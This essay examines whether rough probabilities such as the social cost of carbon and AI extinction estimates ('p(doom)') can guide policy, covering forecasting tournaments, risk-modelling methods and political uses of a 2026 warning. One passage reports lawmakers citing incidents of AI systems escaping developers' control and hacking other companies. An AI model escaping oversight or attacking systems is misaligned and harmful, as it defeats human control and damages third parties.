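Robert Pindyck, an economist at MIT, argued in 2013 that the models used to estimate the social cost of carbon were "close to useless" for analysing policy. The modellers choose a discount rate, which largely determines the answer. They also choose an equation for the damage from warming, with almost no data to base it on for warming of 4°C or 5°C. The models are of very little use for assessing the risk of a catastrophe, which may be the greatest danger. In a later article, Pindyck added that modellers have enough freedom to get almost any result they want, and that using a model makes somebody's opinion look scientific.

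Pindyck was not arguing against climate policy. He later asked several hundred experts about the chance of extreme economic losses and the emission cuts needed to prevent them. Their answers implied an average social cost of carbon of $200 or more, or $80 to $100 after he removed outliers and kept only the more confident experts. In *The Social Cost of Carbon*, Lesser (2025) similarly complains that the figure reflects modellers' preferences, but concludes that governments should not use it to make energy policy. A critic can reject the models without knowing whether the right figure is higher or lower.

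John Weyant, a Stanford researcher who has long organised comparisons of such models, defended them in 2017. He argued that their main value lies in showing how assumptions lead to conclusions, and that weak equations are a reason to improve the research. The original working group had called its results provisional and offered them "with all due humility", but an agency could easily lose those caveats when it copied the $21 figure into a table of costs and benefits.

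EPA's 2023 estimate answered some of Pindyck's criticism by using newer evidence on damage. It still left out most of the harm from extreme weather and from abrupt, irreversible climate change, so his objection about catastrophe stands. But explicit models were easier for outsiders to check than expert opinion. When the earlier federal estimate fell from $50 to $7, GAO could identify the assumption responsible. It would have had much more trouble explaining the same drop in an expert panel's estimate.

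### Carbon removal in climate scenarios

Models also help governments to set temperature targets. The modeller usually starts with the target and looks for the cheapest way to meet it. By the early 2010s emissions had risen so far that in many models warming stayed below 2°C only if huge amounts of carbon dioxide were removed from the air later in the century. The favoured method, which nobody had used on anything like the necessary scale, was to grow plants, burn them for energy and bury the carbon dioxide. The 2014 report of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) included 116 scenarios with a good chance of meeting the target, and Sabine Fuss and colleagues found that 101 of them relied on this method.

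Discounting makes removing carbon later look cheap. If removing a tonne costs $200 in 60 years, that cost is worth $61 today at a discount rate of 2%, but only $11 at 5%. A model that minimises total cost at 5% will therefore tend to put off cutting emissions and remove more carbon later. Johannes Emmerling and colleagues tested this in 2019. When they lowered the rate from 5% to 2%, emissions temporarily exceeded the target's limit by 16% instead of 46%.

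Silke Beck and Martin Mahony, who study the relationship between science and politics, argued in 2017 and 2018 that such scenarios influence policy as well as describe possible futures. Governments wanted paths to ambitious targets, and modellers supplied them by assuming large-scale carbon removal. The IPCC's authority then made an unproven technology look like a normal part of climate policy before the public had debated how much land it would need or how it would affect food supplies. On this account, the scenarios helped politicians keep promising to limit warming to 2°C without making the immediate emissions cuts the promise would otherwise have required.

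Modellers defend their scenarios by saying that each one shows what meeting a target would take under certain assumptions, without predicting that anyone will do it. A scenario that needs billions of tonnes of carbon dioxide removal each year can be read as a warning about delay. In 2018, Detlef van Vuuren and colleagues published scenarios in which changes in diet, faster electrification and other measures greatly reduced the need for removal, though most still needed some. A government could compare these with scenarios that rely more on removal to decide how quickly to cut emissions.

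The defence is right about what the scenarios mean, but Beck and Mahony object to how governments used them. A government following the scenarios as a plan would have started building removal plants early, because the scenarios required removal to grow rapidly. In the early 2020s, the world's bioenergy plants captured only about 2 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year.

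## Can an unreliable probability still inform a decision?

The economists who estimated the social cost of carbon disagreed about damage and discount rates, but they could measure emissions and temperatures. Forecasters who estimate the probability that AI will cause human extinction have much less evidence to work from. In 2024 the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, that these probabilities are too unreliable for governments to use. Whether they can still inform a particular decision depends on how wrong they could be and how accurate they need to be for that decision.

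### Why nobody can check the forecasters

Narayanan and Kapoor find no basis for these probabilities in past events or theory. People have looked for a reference class, a set of similar past events, in animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents that killed many people, but none shows whether anyone will build a superintelligent AI or lose control of it. Some researchers have estimated how much computing power a human-level AI would need by comparing it with the brain. Narayanan and Kapoor consider the assumptions weak, and the estimate would not show whether people could control such an AI.

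The remaining reason to trust an estimate is the forecaster's track record. Someone who has predicted many elections correctly deserves some trust about the next one, but not about whether aliens will land within a year. Narayanan and Kapoor think extinction by AI is also too different from the events that forecasters have shown they can predict.

They add that an ordinary track record is very weak evidence of how well a forecaster handles rare events. In their thought experiment, two forecasters predict different sets of events, whose true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 100%. Both know every true probability, and one reports them exactly. The other never goes below 1%, so they give 1% even to an event with a true probability of one in a million. A judge would need about a hundred million forecasts from each to be 95% sure that the exact forecaster would get the better score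 under the logarithmic score, which uses the logarithm of the probability given to what happened. Under the Brier score, which uses the squared gap between forecast and outcome, it would take about a trillion from each.

The numbers are so large because the forecasters rarely differ, and then only slightly. They differ only on events whose true probability is below the floor ε, here 0.01, and these make up a fraction ε of all events. The expected gap in score on those events is of order ε under the logarithmic score and ε² under the Brier score, so across all events it is of order ε² and ε³ respectively. Luck makes individual scores vary far more, with a variance of about 0.1, and averaging N forecasts reduces the effect of luck only by a factor of √N. The gap becomes visible when N is of order 1/ε⁴, or 10⁸, for the logarithmic score and 1/ε⁶, or 10¹², for the Brier score.

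This result assumes that the forecasters answer different questions. If they answer the same ones, most of the luck cancels out, because their forecasts are identical 99% of the time. Roughly 100,000 questions would then be enough under either score, and fewer if a judge looked only at the lowest forecasts. If a forecaster correctly gave each of 300 unrelated events a 1% probability, there would be less than a 5% chance that none of them happened. A general habit of overstating rare events is therefore easier to detect than Narayanan and Kapoor suggest. But nobody can run this test on extinction, and a forecaster who passed it on 300 other rare events could still be wrong about AI.

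Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that published estimates are too high. People who expect AI to change the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people who worry about extinction may be more likely to take up forecasting. Scoring rules could add to the bias. The logarithmic score gives an infinite penalty to a forecaster who assigns zero probability to something that then happens, so an unsure forecaster does best to lean high. This last effect is less of a fault than it seems, because someone who thinks the true probability is equally likely to be 1% or one in a million should report about 0.5%, which is also the right figure for calculating expected value.

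### Forecasts from 2022 to 2026

The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament in late 2022, and Narayanan and Kapoor consider it the best exercise of its kind. AI experts and superforecasters (people with strong records of predicting mostly political and economic events) spent months trying to persuade one another, with money as an incentive. The median estimate of the probability of extinction from AI by 2100 was 3% among the AI experts and 0.38% among the superforecasters. The middle half of the AI experts' estimates ranged from 0.25% to 12%. A quarter of the superforecasters said 1% or more, and another quarter gave a figure close to zero. The organisers reported that "few minds were changed". A follow-up study traced many of the disagreements to differences in worldview that went beyond AI.

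The Forecasting Research Institute's newer forecasts are mostly about a catastrophe that kills at least a tenth of humanity. In September 2026 it launched the Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO), which asks four leading AI models for their probabilities every week and reports the median. *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) gives the first results, along with forecasts from the institute's panel of human experts.

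| Forecasters | Outcome caused by AI | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI experts, 2022 | Extinction | – | – | 3% |
| Superforecasters, 2022 | Extinction | – | – | 0.38% |
| AI experts, 2026 | Death of a tenth of humanity | 0.3% | 2% | 5% |
| AI models, 2026 | Death of a tenth of humanity | 0.47% | 6% | 12.3% |

The four models' forecasts for 2050 ranged from 1.5% to 7.5%. The institute takes them seriously mainly because the best AI models now forecast ordinary questions about as well as superforecasters. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, agrees about ordinary questions but says researchers still need to learn how far the skill carries over to unusual ones. These include conditional forecasts, such as how an election result would affect the chance of a stock market crash.

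Agreement between AI models is weak evidence. In *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, Kauk (2026) asked 241 models for the probability that AI will cause extinction or similarly permanent disempowerment, with no time limit. The median was 10%, and 90% of the answers lay between 3.5% and 15.8%. When 1,321 AI researchers answered the same question, the equivalent range was 0% to 70%. The models may agree because they learned from the same texts, including published surveys of experts. They mentioned surveys, experts, forecasters or similar sources in 18% of their explanations, and Kauk concludes that their answers are unlikely to be independent judgements. AIRO's models also search the web before they answer, which lets them use new evidence but may lead them to other people's forecasts.

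Narayanan and Kapoor wrote that if they had to rely on anyone's numbers, they would choose the superforecasters'. The case for that choice looks weaker now. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared forecasts with 18 months of actual progress. Superforecasters and the general public had underestimated progress most, while AI experts had done better but also underestimated it. Forecasters can misjudge the speed of progress and still be right about the danger, but they generally think faster progress is more dangerous. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2026 survey, the median expert put the probability of an AI catastrophe by 2050 at 1% if progress is slow and 5% if it is rapid. A superforecaster who gave a low probability partly because they expected slow progress now has a reason to raise it.

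Some newer forecasts can be checked eventually. In the same survey, the median expert gave a 62% probability that by 2050 an AI-driven event will kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage. The median superforecaster gave 70%. Narayanan and Kapoor do not object to governments using forecasts of measurable AI milestones or economic effects, because forecasters can build a relevant track record on them.

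### What a rough number can do

Defenders of forecasting reply that people who refuse to give probabilities still make predictions when they call a risk "negligible" or "serious", and that listeners interpret these words very differently. A number makes the belief explicit, so other people can look for mistakes in it.

Suppose someone puts the probability of an AI catastrophe at one in a million. They also think there is a 1% chance of an AI-assisted cyberattack that shuts down a national power grid, and say that such an attack would raise their probability of catastrophe to one in 1,000. These three numbers contradict each other. The chance of an attack followed by a catastrophe would be 1% of one in 1,000, or one in 100,000, which is already ten times their figure for a catastrophe of any kind. A critic can point this out without knowing the true probability. If the same person had called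 the risk "negligible" and the attack "worrying", the critic could not have checked whether the two claims were consistent. Consistent numbers can still be wrong, so being able to check them is a reason to state beliefs as probabilities, but not a reason to adopt someone else's.

Another reply is that many decisions don't need an accurate number. In *Big Bang, Low Bar*, Price (2023) argues that the worse a possible disaster is, the less likely it has to be before people can safely ignore it. His example is the space shuttle Challenger, which exploded in 1986. NASA's managers said they aimed for a risk of catastrophic failure of 1 in 100,000, while its engineers put the risk at about 1 in 100. For AI, Price suggests commercial aviation as a crude upper limit on acceptable risk, and estimates that about one flight in 10 million has a serious accident. The median superforecaster's estimate of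 0.38% is 38,000 times as high, so the risk would be worth taking seriously even if that estimate were far too high.

A rough estimate is good enough when every plausible value lies on the same side of the cut-off from the two-action model. How often this happens depends on which action the decision-maker is considering. Suppose a catastrophe would cost society 1 million units. A research programme costs 10 units and would remove 1% of the risk, so it is worthwhile if the probability of catastrophe is above 0.1%. A long pause in AI development costs 20,000 units and would remove half the risk, so it is worthwhile if the probability is above 4%.

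| Estimate from the 2022 tournament | Research programme (cut-off 0.1%) | Long pause (cut-off 4%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.38%, median superforecaster | Yes | No |
| 3%, median AI expert | Yes | No |
| 12%, AI expert at the 75th percentile | Yes | Yes |

All three estimates support the research, although the highest is more than 30 times the lowest. Only some support the pause. The most sceptical superforecasters, whose estimates were close to zero, would reject both. Price's argument therefore strongly supports cheap precautions but doesn't settle whether to adopt expensive ones.

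The cut-offs also depend on how much each action would reduce the risk, which a p(doom) does not measure. Narayanan and Kapoor believe restricting AI development would probably increase the risk of extinction. If they are right, a pause can't be justified on safety grounds, however high the probability of catastrophe. But if a pause would reduce the risk, even a fairly low probability might justify it.

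Taken too far, Price's principle would let anyone block a project by imagining a terrible enough outcome. Narayanan and Kapoor make a similar complaint about people who treat extinction as an almost infinite loss, so that even a minuscule probability outweighs everything else. Price accepts that the worry is reasonable in general but says it does not apply to AI, where the claimed probabilities are far from tiny. This answer relies on estimates that Narayanan and Kapoor reject. Price has some support that does not depend on those estimates, however, because he mainly appeals to the worry among leading AI scientists, and he would want people to listen to them even if they gave no numbers.

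He also points out that decision-makers often can't wait for better probabilities, because doing nothing is one of the options. A government that declines to estimate the risk still has to permit or restrict new models. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend policies that suit a range of estimates and help even if the risk is negligible. A government that applied this test strictly would reject any measure whose only benefit was a lower chance of extinction, as if it had set that chance at zero. A reader commenting on "AI as Normal Technology" asked why governments should not also check that their policies would help if the risk were high. Part of Narayanan and Kapoor's answer is that governments need to justify restrictions to the people they restrict, which is a separate matter from whether the risk estimate is accurate.

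### Building estimates from parts

Some researchers try to get better estimates by splitting a catastrophe into smaller questions, as nuclear engineers did. In *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025) ask assessors to trace how each of an AI system's abilities, its knowledge and its access to tools could lead to harm. For each path, the assessors choose a likelihood band and a severity band, and write down their evidence and assumptions. A workbook combines their answers into a report card of absolute risks, meant to help developers and regulators decide what to do with the system.

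Each band spans roughly a factor of ten, because the researchers do not think precise probabilities are possible for events with so little history. The uncertainty grows when an assessor multiplies the bands together. Suppose a harm requires an AI to have a dangerous ability, somebody to misuse it and the misuse to succeed, and the probability of each step is between 1% and 10%. The probability of the harm is then between one in a million and one in 1,000. An assessor could use this range to show that the risk is below a cut-off of 1%, but not to tell whether it is below a cut-off of one in 10,000.

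Wisakanto and colleagues acknowledge that AI is harder to analyse than a reactor. Engineers can divide a power system into parts with known failure rates, such as generators, transformers and breakers, but a modern AI model has no such parts and may fail in ways its designers did not imagine. They compare the task to modelling a control system that could rewrite its own logic while running. Their method can therefore miss ways of failing, as a fault tree can, and the problem is probably worse for AI. The most dependable part of the method's output may be the written list of assumptions, which a critic can check line by line.

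Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, take a narrower approach and model one detailed scenario at a time. They tested it on cyberattacks by criminals and other attackers who use AI. For each scenario, they first estimate the number of attackers, how often each attacks, the chance of success at each step and the damage from a successful attack, all without AI. Experts then judge how these figures would change if attackers had a model that could solve test problems up to each of about five levels of difficulty. Each expert gives a best guess, a lowest and a highest plausible value, and a level of confidence that the true value lies in that range, and can revise these answers after a group discussion. A computer then draws thousands of values from the experts' ranges to produce a range for the total damage. A single scenario can take experts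 up to a month of part-time work.

An unreliable risk estimate can still help a government compare defences. Suppose 100 criminal groups each make 20 attacks a year, 4% of the attacks succeed and each success does $500,000 of damage. The annual loss is $40 million. A defence that halves the success rate saves $20 million, while one that prevents a quarter of the attacks saves $10 million. If each successful attack really did $5 million of damage, these totals would be ten times too low, but the first defence would still save twice as much as the second. However, the government would need to know the damage to decide whether a defence that costs $15 million is worth buying. The comparison could also be wrong if attackers responded to a lower success rate, for example by launching more attacks. Murray and colleagues do not model how the chance of success affects the number of attackers.

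Researchers secretly changed three of the twelve probabilities they sent to a cybersecurity reviewer to test whether an expert would notice bad inputs. He objected to all three. This is encouraging, but it involved only one person, and it shows that he recognised figures he disagreed with, not that the other nine were right. Real attacks may provide a better test. One of the risk models predicts a large rise in a type of ransomware attack once AI systems master a particular set of security problems, and security companies should be able to see whether this happens.

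Murray and colleagues' method gives no figure for the total risk from AI. They found that experts could make credible estimates only for very detailed scenarios, which left too many others uncovered. They also expect their totals to be too low where rare, enormous losses make up much of the risk. They propose using the method to choose which defences to strengthen and which uncertainties to investigate and, more ambitiously, to help set risk thresholds.

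### A panel of 272 experts

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) covered many more risks in much less detail. It reports a Delphi study, a survey in which experts see one another's anonymous answers and can revise their own, with three rounds between September and November 2025. For each of 24 risks, experts divided 100 points among five levels of harm to show how likely they thought each level was over the next five years. They did this once assuming that companies and governments would take no further precautions, and again assuming that they would take practical, cost-effective ones. The top level, "catastrophic", meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses, or comparable damage to things such as democracy.

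| Risk | Catastrophic harm, no new precautions (95% interval for the panel's average) | With practical precautions |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% (16.9–26.4%) | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% (15.1–27.5%) | 12% |
| Concentration of power | 18.0% (12.1–24.8%) | 11% |
| Competition between developers or states | 16.6% (12.0–21.6%) | 7% |
| False information | 12.8% (8.9–18.1%) | 5–10% |

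The intervals show how uncertain the panel's average is, and individual experts differed much more. Saeri and colleagues found that the experts disagreed most about how likely catastrophe was. They describe the results as a summary of what the experts believe, not as real-world frequencies, and warn that the panel may be more worried than experts who did not take part. They still argue that a 10% chance of catastrophe within five years would be intolerable under many systems for managing risk. This conclusion depends on the absolute figures and on a very broad definition of catastrophe. Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* (2026) reported odds of one in five for harm "that could kill millions", although a purely financial loss would also have counted as a catastrophe.

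The ranking is more useful than the percentages, but still rough. The intervals for the top five risks overlap, so their exact order means little. The experts rated only the risks they knew about, and between 34 and 163 of them rated each one, so a risk could rank highly because its specialists were unusually pessimistic. Overreliance on AI ranked twentieth for severity, but eighth when everyone chose their three greatest concerns from the whole list.

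Comparing the two sets of assumptions avoids part of this problem, because the same people answered under both. By the panel's estimates, competition between developers or states is the least likely of the first four risks in the table to cause a catastrophe if people take precautions. But precautions lower its probability by about ten percentage points, as much as for any other risk. A government that ranks risks by the danger remaining after precautions would put competition low on its list, whereas one that ranks them by how much precautions help might put it near the top. Neither government could decide what to do next from the study alone, because Saeri and colleagues did not specify the precautions or ask what they would cost. But the results could reasonably change which risks a government investigates first.

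### Comparing safeguards

Asking forecasters about specific safeguards comes closer to informing a decision. In *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 skilled forecasters about the risk of a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people. The median expert put the annual probability at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI models reached several specified levels of ability. The experts then considered two safeguards, one of which involved screening customers and their orders for suspicious requests. According to the institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, the two together brought the forecast risk back near its original level.

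Nobody can verify the 0.3%, but as with similar reactor designs, the comparison could still hold if the experts consistently overstated the risk. A mistake about the safeguards would undermine the comparison more. If attackers could easily buy from a supplier that does no screening, the experts would have overrated screening even if they had judged the original risk well.

Absolute probabilities matter when a government is deciding whether to pay for any safeguard. If it has already decided to pay for one of two equally expensive safeguards, it only needs to know which works better. Lowering the probability from 1.5% to 0.3% would save at least 1,200 lives a year on average, or at least 120 if all the experts' probabilities were ten times too high. Before paying, the government needs to know which figure is closer to the truth, unless it would be willing to pay to save 120.

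## What work do extinction probabilities do in public argument about AI?

The best-known extinction estimate of 2026 came in a reply to a social media post. On 8 September, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and accused it and OpenAI, his previous employer, of "gambling with our lives". According to Axios, his post drew more than 110 million views. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on preventing misalignment, replied that Coxon was right, and put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade above 10%. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) also quotes him as saying that he thought the company was trying its best but did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly outperforms people at almost everything.

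The estimate changed as people repeated it. Maxwell (2026) reported in *Anthropic Researcher Says There's 10% Chance of AI Killing 'All Humans'* that Hubinger considered the current risks low but was worried about future systems. A week later, Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, gave the deadline as 2030, although Hubinger had said ten years. Coxon's post had said "by the end of the decade", so Shendruk may have combined the two. If the risk were the same every year, a 10% chance over ten years would be about a 4% chance by the end of 2030.

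### Who used the warning

Politicians responded to the warnings within a day, as Cove reported in *Anthropic researchers warn AI could ‘kill all humans’ within a decade*. Lori Trahan, a Democratic congresswoman, said the warnings should force Congress to act. Anna Paulina Luna, a Republican, called for a special session on superintelligence. Senator Bernie Sanders said the people building the technology had admitted that it could threaten humanity. Common Dreams quotes him citing this as the reason for his upcoming bill to ban superintelligence.

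But Sen. Bernie Sanders's office had announced the bill five days before Coxon resigned. The announcement, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, gives no probability of disaster. Sanders and his co-sponsor, Representative Greg Casar, cited recent incidents in which AI systems had escaped their developers' control and hacked other companies, and developers' earlier promises to stop if their safeguards fell behind. In a Wall Street Journal article, *AI Is a Threat to Everything the American People Hold Dear*, Sanders had already listed "maybe the human race" among the things AI could harm, after jobs, equality and democracy.

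Hubinger's estimate therefore can't have informed the decision to propose a ban. In Boswell's terms, Sanders's use of the warning was substantiating. It helped him that people inside a leading company thought their product might kill everyone, but he didn't need the number, and an estimate of 5% or 30% would have helped about as much. The warning is more likely to have informed Luna's request, because a legislator can reasonably decide to look into a danger before she knows what to do about it.

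Some people who rejected the estimate also used it, to argue for opposite government policies. The computer scientist Cal Newport first responded with an essay called *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*. In *Superintelligence is a fairy tale but chasing it can still cause harm*, he explained that the employees' apparent willingness to risk such a disaster had persuaded him to call for intervention against the companies, because he no longer expected such strange people to act reasonably. Perry Metzger, who chairs a group that wants limits on AI regulation, also thought extinction implausible. He told reporters that the people warning about it were "nuts" and stressed the benefits of moving fast.

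Boswell's theory suggested that supporters of a ban would cite high probabilities and supporters of rapid development would attack those probabilities as unscientific. Metzger roughly fits that prediction, but Newport and Shendruk don't, because both attack the idea behind the estimate even though they are also hostile to the companies.

Gold (2026), in *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes*, objects that most people take a percentage from Hubinger, Anthropic's head of alignment science, as an expert's measurement. Gold wants researchers to explain the dangers without attaching a number. Shendruk similarly argues that the figure has no data behind it and that people believe it because of Hubinger's reputation. Fortune (2026) raised a more practical concern after reporting the estimate, asking, "So what do we do about it?"

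### Similar estimates, different policies

Public figures have answered that question very differently, even when their estimates are close.

| Speaker | Estimate | Policy |
|---|---|---|
| Dario Amodei, head of Anthropic | 10–25% chance of a catastrophic outcome | Keep building, but at a controlled pace and under government rules |
| Geoffrey Hinton, who left Google in 2023 | 10–20% chance of human extinction | Ban superintelligence until scientists agree it is safe and the public supports it |
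| Lina Khan, former head of the US Federal Trade Commission | 15% chance of doom | Enforce competition and consumer law |
| Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar | None | Ban superintelligence permanently and pause advanced AI until a regulator has set rules |
| Donald Trump | None, but called the danger a "hoax" | Build quickly, with little regulation |

*The AI doomers are getting doomier* (2025) mentions the extinction estimate Lina Khan gave in a 2023 podcast interview. She said she had to stay an optimist, so she would choose a lower number, maybe 15%. In early 2024 her agency, which enforced competition and consumer law, ordered five companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, to explain their investments and partnerships. She could have done the same with an estimate of 1%, because her policy followed from the powers of her office.

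Hinton told CNN in August 2026 that anybody who gives a probability of extinction from AI is "just making a wild guess", Axios reported. In 2023 he declined to sign an open letter calling for a pause in AI development, and told NPR that if people in America stopped, people in China would not. In October 2025 he signed a statement calling for a ban on superintelligence. In between, his estimate rose from about 10% to 10–20%, which seems too small a rise to explain why he signed the statement but not the letter. He may not have changed his mind about China, however, because the letter covered all systems more advanced than those of the time, and the statement only superintelligence.

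Elon Musk, who has put the risk at around 20%, signed the 2023 letter and launched his own AI company, xAI, less than four months later.

Amodei's policy depends heavily on what China might do. *P(doom)* (Ronacher, 2026) quotes his worry that China could come to dominate the world if America held back and China broke its promise to do the same. Amodei therefore wants any agreement either to have "ironclad verifiability" or to be so limited that cheating would not threaten America's survival. Ronacher, a programmer, agrees with Amodei's observations and many of his concerns but draws almost the opposite conclusion. He wants companies to let everyone download their models, because he thinks that would spread the benefits and make AI development easier to control.

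Trump, too, cites competition with China. On 14 September, he said efforts to limit AI were part of a "SICK conspiracy" (AP, *Trump calls AI risks a ‘hoax,’ claims ‘conspiracy’ against AI, data centers*, 2026). He also warned that any slowdown would squander America's lead (Basu, *I am the Hoax Buster*, 2026).

He later came to accept that AI posed some risk, but he still opposed strict rules, and his argument about China did not change. On 4 October he announced an AI task force called the "Super Intelligence Force", the Washington Examiner reported. In November he told reporters "I don't mind guardrails", according to Reuters, as long as they did not leave the United States far behind China. Two weeks later, Bloomberg quoted him telling foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management but that his government opposed "any form of robust regulation".

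### The level of risk and the change in risk

A p(doom) cannot settle disagreements about AI policy, because the case for a policy depends on how much it would change the risk. Suppose two AI developers each put the risk of extinction at 10% if they carry on. One believes that quitting would raise the risk to 10.1%, because less careful rivals would take its place, while the other believes that quitting would lower it to 9.9%. The first therefore concludes that it should stay, and the second that it should quit. With 8 billion people alive, each expects its choice to prevent 8 million deaths on average. They would reach the same conclusions if the starting risk were 2% or 50%, provided that quitting changed it by the same amount.

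A small disagreement about rivals is enough to produce this result. Suppose a developer has a 20% chance of being the first to build superintelligence, and its system would cause extinction with a probability of 8%. Rivals have the other 80% chance of being first, and their systems would cause extinction with a probability of 10.5%. The total risk is

0.2 × 8% + 0.8 × 10.5% = 10%.

If the developer quits, there is a probability *f* that a rival builds the system it would have built. Otherwise, nobody does. The total risk then becomes

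0.2 × *f* × 10.5% + 0.8 × 10.5%.

| Chance that a rival fills the gap (*f*) | Risk if the developer quits | Safer choice |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 10.5% | Stay |
| 80% | 10.1% | Stay |
| 70% | 9.9% | Quit |
| 0% | 8.4% | Quit |

The break-even value of *f* is about 76%, so two developers who agree on every other number in the model could still make opposite choices if one puts *f* at 80% and the other at 70%. Quitting might also change how rivals behave. If weaker competition let them take more care, and this cut their risk from 10.5% to 10%, quitting would lower the total risk to 9.6% even with *f* at 80%.

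Marks, who leads Anthropic's work on supervising AI systems and was writing in a personal capacity, said developers continue despite the danger because of commercial incentives and because they believe they are racing against less responsible developers. The model represents this belief by setting the rivals' figure at 10.5% and the developer's own at 8%. The belief is convenient for a company, and if two companies each think the other is more dangerous, at least one of them is wrong. Coxon, who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, said that neither was acting responsibly.

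Marks stays at Anthropic because he hopes his safety research will reduce the risk. He could be right about that even if Anthropic is wrong to continue, since his leaving would have a different effect from the whole company stopping. Another Anthropic employee, whose work makes the models more capable, has written that this work reduces existential risk overall but has about a 25% chance of being a terrible mistake. That 25% is more relevant to the employee's choice than any p(doom), because it concerns the effect of the work.

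The level of risk does matter when a policy removes a fixed share of it, as in the earlier example of a long pause. But supporters of a ban would still have to show that it would reduce the risk rather than just move the work to another country. Sanders and Casar try to address this in their bill, which directs the government to seek international agreements and use export controls. The ban's effect on safety therefore depends partly on whether other countries would comply, which is also Amodei's concern.

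Sanders and Casar's bill does not use risk estimates to decide whether somebody may build a particular system. Their summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, defines superintelligence by its abilities, such as matching or exceeding human thinking across a broad range of tasks. A developer who built such a system would be breaking the law even if they could show that it had only a one-in-a-billion chance of causing a disaster.

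People can also agree on how likely extinction is and disagree about other losses. In the passage Ronacher quotes, Amodei fears Chinese dominance. Someone who shared his estimate of the danger from AI but feared China less might accept an agreement that was harder to verify.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer who has warned about superintelligence for more than two decades, is one of the best-known critics of p(doom), though Shendruk lists Yudkowsky's own estimate as above 95%. People often credit him with the term, but he considers it unhelpful. He would rather ask people what minimum policy they think would prevent extinction. He also doubts that forcing rough intuitions into numbers helps people think better.

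His question at least makes people name an action. Others who worry about AI replied that no policy makes extinction impossible, and that several measures might work together when none would be enough alone. Some preferred to ask for the probability of disaster under each of several policies. The developers in the example need this kind of answer, because they have to know whether the risk, which is 10% if they stay, would be 9.9% or 10.1% if they quit.

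### Estimates as a badge

People often suspect that somebody who states a p(doom) has another motive, because the figure supports so many policies. Isaac King, who is himself worried about extinction, argued that p(doom) had become a badge of the community concerned about AI. He thought that some members gave a high figure to show they belonged, and that outsiders found the term easy to mock. King called this complete speculation, informed by a lot of arguing on Twitter.

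Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues studied the same community more carefully in *Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (2024). They described how web forums, career advice, forecasting, research and prize competitions bring together people interested in existential risk and in effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. These activities reinforce one another, so a newcomer is likely to meet the same ideas in several places. The study makes it plausible that belonging to the community influences people's estimates, but it does not measure how much.

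People who found the arguments convincing might also have sought one another out, which would produce the same pattern. AI experts' estimates in the 2022 forecasting tournament varied too much for a high estimate to be a condition of membership in this community. Hinton and Khan both gave figures of 10% or more after spending most of their careers outside it.

Paul Christiano, a leading safety researcher, long expected AI to develop fairly gradually and safely. Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (2026) reports that he now sees a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control in the very near term. New evidence may have changed his mind, but pressure from a worried community would have pushed him in the same direction.

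### Fear as advertising

Critics of the companies more often suspect a commercial motive. *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (Jacobin, 2026) and *Big AI Wants You to Believe It Could Destroy the World* (Marx, 2026) argue that warnings of extinction impress investors because they make the product sound immensely powerful. The timing seemed to support this, since Hubinger posted his estimate weeks before Anthropic's initial public offering, which could have valued the company at $2 trillion.

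Serazio (2026), in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch*, makes the more modest claim that the warnings can be sincere and still work as advertising, whether or not anyone intends it. He points out that researchers and executives issued very similar warnings in March 2023, before investors put hundreds of billions of dollars into AI. But the products improved greatly over that period, so the investment may have had little to do with the warnings.

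There is some evidence against a deliberate campaign. AI shares fell during the September warnings, as Lennard (2026) acknowledges in *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*. Axios' *The AI twilight zone* (2026) describes the companies as "in full panic" about the public's dislike of AI, even before the warnings. Hubinger had also admitted that his employer did not know how to control the product it hoped to build, which would be an unlikely message for an advertising campaign.

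Coxon said that executives and senior researchers expressed more fear in private than they did to the press. If they were using fear to sell AI, they would have reason to show more of it in public. Coxon is only one witness, but Axios' reporters had spoken to dozens of people inside the companies over several months and found them increasingly frightened. None of this refutes Serazio's claim. The warnings evidently did not deter investors, since Anthropic's share sale in November was the largest on record, according to the Associated Press.

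Several of the people involved also held these views before they had AI to sell. Sam Altman wrote in February 2015, ten months before he and others announced OpenAI, that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. Amodei and Christiano published a paper on AI safety in 2016, five years before Amodei co-founded Anthropic. Joe Carlsmith joined the grant-maker Open Philanthropy in 2019 and studied the dangers of AI there for years before joining Anthropic. In 2022 he put the chance of an existential catastrophe from power-seeking AI by 2070 above 10%.

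This history is good evidence that they were sincere. It is weaker evidence against the advertising explanation, because someone who expects AI to be extraordinarily powerful has reason both to fear it and to start a company to build it. Such a person can give investors and legislators the same honest account of what AI might do, and each group may act on a different part of it.

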